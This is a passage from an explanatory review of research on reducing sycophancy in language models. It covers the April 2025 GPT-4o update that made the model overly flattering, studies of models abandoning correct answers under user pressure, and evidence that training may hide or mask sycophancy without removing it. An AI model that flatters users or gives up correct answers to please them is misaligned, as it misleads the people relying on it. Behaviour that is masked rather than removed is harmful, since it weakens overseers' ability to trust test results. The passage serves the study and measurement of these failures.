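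The standard methods mostly failed this test. On replies that condone animal abuse, for example, they worked as well as the researchers' new method, RepSelect, before the attack, but the attack completely undid their effect. RepSelect avoids changing the features that unwanted text shares with ordinary text, because later fine-tuning tends to restore them. After the attack, its reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best standard method, depending on the model and the content. These ratios are large partly because the standard methods had little effect left. Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning gave better results before the attack and worse results after it. A developer who chooses the method with the best immediate score may therefore get one whose effects last less well.

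Later training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless data reduced its bad behaviour in standard tests, but certain cues could still bring some of it back. If sycophancy works the same way, a model that scores low on it after a final round of clean training may still be sycophantic in conversations that resemble the original training data.

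These findings make some erosion plausible, because targeted training is itself only fine-tuning, often on a small dataset. But the studies do not show how quickly the gains from consistency training or SMART would fade under ordinary further training, such as on code or customer-service conversations, or whether gains from broad corrective data last longer than gains from narrow data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

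A model can become more sycophantic from one version to the next, as the one behind ChatGPT did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that an update had made the model overly flattering, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

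OpenAI further trained GPT-4o using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

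If this account is right, GPT-4o's resistance to sycophancy depended on a reward keeping its relative weight in every round of training. The update unintentionally weakened that resistance. But the account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release because it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It has since said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as fabrication as reasons to block a launch.

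### Comparing scores between versions

OpenAI describes its safety tests for major releases in public documents called system cards. Suppose one card reports that a model gave way to users in 12% of test conversations and the next card reports 6%. The drop is good news for users, but it combines several effects:

difference between versions = effect of targeted training + effect of all other changes + effect of changes to the test.

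The newer model may have a different base model, more training data and new reward signals. It may also be more confident in its answers, and Yao and colleagues' distinction between gap and push implies that greater confidence alone would lower the flip rate. A lower fabrication rate is just as ambiguous, because the newer model may have learned more facts, decline more questions or write shorter answers. A new judge model or a new set of prompts could change either rate.

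To isolate the effect of targeted training, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the corrective data and run the same tests on both versions. Mytsyk and colleagues could make a comparison close to this because they worked with small open models and held everything else fixed. As the GPT-4o episode showed, changes that seem beneficial individually can do harm in combination, so the same corrective dataset may have a different effect in the next version of a model.

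## Whether the disposition changed or only its expression

A lower score on a sycophancy test shows that a model now gives fewer sycophantic answers on that test, but not whether its disposition changed. A disposition is a tendency that stays stable across situations, such as leaning towards whatever the user believes, whether the user states an opinion, objects to an answer or submits a poem. If only its expression changed, the improvement depends on cues from the training data, such as the words "I think the answer is" before a multiple-choice question. The difference matters because users will create situations that no developer tested.

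### What each hypothesis predicts

If training changed the disposition, sycophancy should fall by a similar amount under new wording, in new subjects and in other forms, and stay fairly low when an instruction invites agreement. If training changed only the response to certain cues, the fall should shrink as the tests become less similar to those cues.

A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Suppose a model agrees with a user's claim when

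w × e + b > 0.

Here e is the model's own evidence about the claim, which is negative when its activations represent the claim as false. The weight w is how much that evidence counts, and b is the pull towards agreeing with the claim just because the user said it. A sycophantic model has a large b or a small w. A change of disposition would lower b or raise w in every situation, while a surface change would do so only where the trained cues appear. Either change could happen while e stays the same.

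A third possibility is that training overcorrects, pushing b so low that the model disputes users in general. That tendency would be stable across situations, so it would count as a disposition, but not the one the developer wanted.

### The argument from distant tests

The usual case for a real change is an argument with two premises:

1. Sycophancy fell in situations far from the training data.
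2. A change in the response to surface cues could not produce such a fall.

Therefore, training changed the disposition.

The evidence that training reduces sycophancy in situations far from those trained on is mixed. Reductions have carried over well to new subjects, partly to new forms of pressure and hardly at all from factual questions to flattery. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) found similar unevenness within a single study. It trained five models using GRPO with a reward that had several parts, one of which targeted claims of authority, and then ran the tests of Sharma and colleagues. When the user named a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points in all five models, which is clear evidence of transfer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", it fell by 0 to 4 points, which could be no change. The extra praise for work that the user claimed as their own fell by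 2 to 7 points.

How far a test is from the training data also depends on the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, sent four scripted objections to two small models after they had answered general-knowledge questions correctly. Qwen2.5 1.5B switched to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases after a bare "Are you sure?" and in 37.7% after an emotional appeal. Llama 3.2 1B switched more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than after "Are you sure?" (37.8%). A developer who tests transfer only on the objection that a model already resists will overestimate how well the training transfers.

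The same study shows how a model could appear less sycophantic when only its wording has changed. Llama dropped its correct answer without giving another in 8.2% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. A flip rate that counts only new wrong answers misses these cases, so training could lower it by teaching a model to give vague replies instead of wrong ones. Automatic graders can also miss capitulation because of how it is worded. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, even though the model has abandoned it. A grader that searched only for the correct answer would have missed 18 to 24 points of capitulation in these two models.

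Lower sycophancy in situations far from training does not by itself show that the disposition changed. It does rule out narrow surface cues, since a model that had only learned to ignore one phrase would not improve where the phrase is absent. But a broad rule of style, such as disputing what users say, would also lower sycophancy on every subject and in many formats. This happened in the arithmetic experiment on reflection training, where the trained model disputed more than half of users' correct answers.

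A milder style could have a similar effect with less damage. Aamir and Bin Adil describe a finding that steering a model towards a doubting or scrutinising character reduced sycophancy by 68% to 98% as much as steering with a purpose-built sycophancy direction. The two directions were largely unrelated, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right. Sycophancy can therefore fall across many situations because a model has become more sceptical, while whatever the sycophancy direction represents is unchanged. Whether that counts as a cure depends on how selective the scepticism is.

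The argument also assumes that the visible cues in the training data limit what a model can learn from it. DPO experiments by Blank and colleagues count against this, because data with no visible sycophancy made a model much more sycophantic. Each of six training methods that contrast a chosen answer with a rejected one raised sycophancy at least as much as the original DPO run. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy made little difference. If neutral-looking data can strengthen a broad tendency, narrow-looking data might weaken one. A fall in sycophancy in situations far from the training data therefore rules out the simplest surface explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model became less sycophantic or just more sceptical in general.

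### A signal that survives training

Evidence from inside models could in principle show whether training changed the disposition or only its expression. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) concludes that models that agree with a false belief detect the error and agree regardless, and that training against sycophancy masks the mechanism involved without removing it.

Pandey compared two tasks that used different facts. In one, a user writes "I believe the answer is …, am I correct?" with either a wrong or a right answer. In the other, the model judges whether a bare statement is true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the model's attention heads by how much their output differed between the wrong and the right version. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve open models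 from five companies, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. In Gemma, the overlap stayed at 13 when Pandey replaced the true/false task with another that required a judgement of correctness, but removing that judgement reduced it to 5. The shared heads therefore seem to carry a signal meaning roughly "this is wrong".

When Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma, the model went from agreeing with 28% of users who were wrong to agreeing with 81%. Its accuracy on true/false statements hardly changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help Gemma resist users who are wrong, but it can judge statements on their own without them.

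This result differs across models. Qwen3-8B initially agreed with every wrong user, and silencing its shared heads lowered the rate by 61 points instead of raising it. Its true/false accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance on a two-way question, so the lack of change is weak evidence. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models. Sycophancy did rise in Llama 3.1 70B when the direction separating wrong from right claims was removed from its activations.

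Pandey then used DPO to train two models against sycophancy on 1,000 pairs. The preferred answer corrected the user in the half of the prompts where the user was wrong and agreed in the half where the user was right. A sham run on the same prompts, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped at random, showed the effect of further training alone. To measure the signal, Pandey trained a probe to tell wrong users from right ones and tested it on true and false statements, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

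| Model | Sycophancy before (%) | Sycophancy after (%) | Probe before | Probe after | Probe after sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52 | 28 | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, but the probe scores stayed within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of disposition. The held-out questions used the same single-turn template as the training data, so the fall in sycophancy doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to very different situations. Each model was apparently tested with only 50 wrong users, so Gemma's 24-point fall has a margin of error of about 19 points. The margin of 0.05 is narrower than the uncertainty of the probe scores. Pandey's confidence interval for one Gemma probe runs from 0.77 to 0.89, and overlapping intervals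 cannot establish that two scores are equivalent. The balanced data was meant to prevent constant disagreement, but the paper doesn't report how often the trained models still agreed with users who were right.

A second comparison is between two Meta models with the same base weights and different post-training. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with 39% of users who were wrong, and Llama 3.3 70B with 3.5%. Of the top 72 heads, 57 were shared in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Removing the direction for wrong claims raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 points in Llama 3.3. Meta changed much else in the post-training, so this is evidence about what can accompany a large fall in sycophancy, not about the effect of targeted training.

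### Two readings of the surviving signal

On Pandey's reading, training changed only the route from the signal to the answer, so a prompt that restored the old route could bring the sycophancy back. This is plausible because inoculated models have returned to unwanted behaviour when a short instruction called for it. The shared heads also seem to predate such training, since Pandey found a significant overlap in a base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Someone with access to a model's weights could disable the heads and restore the agreement directly.

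On the opposing reading, both hypotheses predict that the signal survives, so its survival is not evidence for masking. The signal, e in the formula above, encodes that a claim is wrong, while sycophancy lies in w and b. A model that had lost all its sycophancy would still have the signal, and would be worse at correcting people without it.

Pandey's own data supports this objection. When developers used DPO to turn Mistral 7B into an assistant called Zephyr, sycophancy rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, but the similarity between the two rankings of heads barely changed, going from 0.846 to 0.848. If the structure persists whether sycophancy rises or falls, we can't infer from its persistence which way the tendency moved.

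The Llama comparison can even be read as evidence of a deeper change. With the direction for wrong claims removed, Llama 3.1 would agree with about 50% of wrong users and Llama 3.3 with about 31%. Sycophancy fell by about 1.5 in total on the probit scale. Roughly 0.5 of that fall remains without the direction, which suggests a weaker pull towards agreement (b). The other 1.0 comes from a stronger effect of the signal, as though the newer model gave more weight to its own evidence (w). Developers would hope for this second change, because it would mean the model acts more on errors it recognises. The calculation is rough, since removing a direction may disturb other things, and it covers only one pair of models and one template.

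Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) make a general version of this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separating the concepts that a model encodes from those it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may encode an applicant's gender but should not use it to decide. To show that a model relies on a concept, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the output changes.

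Fel and colleagues used this idea to limit sycophancy during the kind of DPO that Blank and colleagues had studied. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = DPO loss + λ × (influence of the concept on the preference)².

The preference is the model's margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the penalty reduced sycophancy without any change to the preference data, and the models kept their general abilities. A newly fitted probe could still detect the concept afterwards. A model may therefore use a concept less even if a probe can still detect it.

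### Where the user's opinion takes effect

Whether training could mask sycophancy also depends on how sycophancy arises. If a model first computes the right answer and a later step replaces it, training could block that step and leave the earlier steps unchanged. If the user's opinion shapes the answer from the start, there is no earlier right answer for training to recover this way.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, argued that the user's opinion takes over late in a model's computation. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion from the user, and the models agreed with that opinion 63.7% of the time on average. They then used a technique called the logit lens to see what answer a model would give if its computation stopped at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's was ahead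 in the first ten layers. The user's answer took a clear lead at around layer 19, and the wider effects on the model's activations peaked later, near layer 23.

Wang and colleagues describe an override of knowledge in their title and conclusion, but "override" doesn't fit their curves well. When the user had stated an opinion, the model did not form a strong preference for the right answer at any layer. They note this and conclude that the opinion prevents the preference from emerging.

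The logit lens shows only information that is already in the form of an answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used patching to look for earlier effects. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on a question with a wrong opinion, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the plain question, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Recovery began around layer 12, although the answer became readable only after layer 16. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which changes the model's output without any opinion. Patching then had almost no effect until layer 17. The user's opinion therefore seems to enter before the model retrieves an answer and to bias that retrieval.

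In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Silencing them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. When the user described an answer without naming it, proposed it in a second turn or asked a question with no options, 8 of the 10 most important heads in Llama were the same as in the original format. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", only 4 were the same, and other heads suppressed the model's first answer. This may be why the training in *Pressure, What Pressure?* reduced agreement with named answers much more than it reduced giving in when the user only expressed doubt.

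These results seem to contradict Pandey's, since silencing Chen and colleagues' heads lowers sycophancy, while silencing Pandey's raised it in Gemma. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. If so, Pandey's heads carry e in the formula and Chen and colleagues' carry b. That would fit Gemma well but not Qwen3-8B, where silencing Pandey's heads lowered sycophancy.

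Pandey also reports a late override in small models, based on the gap at each layer between trials in which the model resisted the user and trials in which it agreed. In Gemma 2 2B this gap peaked about three quarters of the way through the network and had more than halved by the end. But a large gap in the middle layers does not show that the right answer was ahead in the trials that ended in agreement. In Llama 3.1 70B the gap grew steadily to the last layer, with no sign of an override. The evidence for a suppressed right answer is therefore weak even in small models, and weaker in large ones. Chen and colleagues tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is also uncertain whether larger models have the early opinion heads.

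The attention heads that carry the user's opinion are the better place to look for a change in disposition. If targeted training changed the disposition, these heads should have less influence afterwards, including in formats absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues did not compare models before and after training against sycophancy, and Pandey's before-and-after tests covered the error signal instead.

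### Persona vectors

In 2025, Anthropic tried to act on dispositions more directly using persona vectors, which are steering directions for traits such as sycophancy or hallucination.

Researchers can use the vector in two ways. Subtracting it while the model writes moves the output away from the trait, but leaves the weights as they were, so the effect ends when the subtraction ends. The alternative is to add the vector during fine-tuning, which researchers call preventative steering. The activations h become

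h + c × v,

where v is the vector and c its strength, and the vector is absent when the model is in use. The reasoning is the same as for inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the instruction.

The method appeals to anyone who wants to control a disposition because it targets the trait rather than particular prompts. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination from 4–34% to 89–100%, then repeated the training with the vector at increasing strengths. The table shows the results at the highest strength, c = 3. Its last two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test, in the hallucination runs.

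| Model | Sycophancy, steered (%) | Hallucination, steered (%) | Harmful requests, unsteered (%) | Harmful requests, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The vectors prevented only part of either trait. Llama's sycophancy fell the most, while its hallucination hardly fell. The hallucination vector changed how the models responded to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Most of that change occurred at vector strengths where more than 96% of the hallucination remained. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that the vector counteracted this. General knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant, so the usual checks would not have revealed the side effect.

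Each result comes from a single run, and the study tested preventing a model from acquiring a trait, not removing one it already had. Even so, the results are a reason not to equate a vector with the trait it is named after. If a direction labelled "hallucination" mostly governs refusal, a lower reading along it after training would be poor evidence that the model had become less inclined to fabricate.

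Yang and colleagues cite work that traced persona vectors through training and found them largely formed and stable by early mid-training, before supervised fine-tuning. If that is right, a small corrective dataset at the end of post-training probably changes how a model uses existing directions rather than creating or deleting them. Some models may also have more than one direction to change, since Llama represents factual and opinion sycophancy separately.

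### Measurements that would separate the hypotheses

The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for a model after training, compared with the same model before training. "Untrained form" means a kind of pressure that did not appear in the training data.

| Measurement | Sycophantic disposition weakened | Only trained cues lost their effect | Model disagrees more in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong users, untrained form | Falls | Hardly changes | Falls |
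| Agreement with right users | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Agreement with wrong users when told to agree | Lower than before training | About as high as before | Lower than before training |
| Influence of opinion heads, untrained form | Weaker | Unchanged | May be unchanged |
| Probe for recognition of error | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Pandey took the measurement in the last row, which cannot distinguish the hypotheses. The first two rows together can distinguish them, without access to the model's internals. A developer would have to test the model with both right and wrong users, in several forms not used in training, and record whether it kept, changed or withdrew its answer.

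A model could do well on the first two rows by giving less weight to everything in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues found that models that resist users also tend to resist reliable sources, and in experiments by Ma and colleagues, yielding to pressure shared components with updating on evidence. Adding users who supply real evidence, and others who supply false evidence, would expose such a model.

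Researchers could also test how quickly the treated model relearns sycophancy by fine-tuning it on sycophantic examples and counting how many it takes for the old rate to return. A quick return would suggest that the tendency had survived in some form. But judging whether the return was quick requires comparison with a model that never had the tendency, which is difficult to set up because base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

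Internal measurements also need to be tested on new data. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in a model's activations that would show, before the model replied to an objection, whether it was about to give way. In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction separated the two outcomes with a score of 0.81, but on questions they had not used to build it, the score was 0.53, close to chance. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance for practical use. The same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had objected at all, so the method itself was working.

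Their checks are a sensible minimum for any claim that a tendency has gone or survived. They held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question are nearly duplicates. They repeated the analysis with shuffled labels to see what score meaningless data would produce, and confirmed that the method could find a direction known to exist. Their negative result applies to two very small models and one position in the text, so it doesn't show that larger models lack such a direction. It does suggest that detecting when a model is about to give in to the user is harder than detecting an error in the user's claim, and giving in is closer to the disposition in question.

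A probe fitted before training can also fail afterwards for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Fel and colleagues describe three: the concept may move to a different direction, disappear from the layer under study, or persist in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Researchers should therefore refit the probe after training and try a nonlinear one before concluding that the concept is gone.
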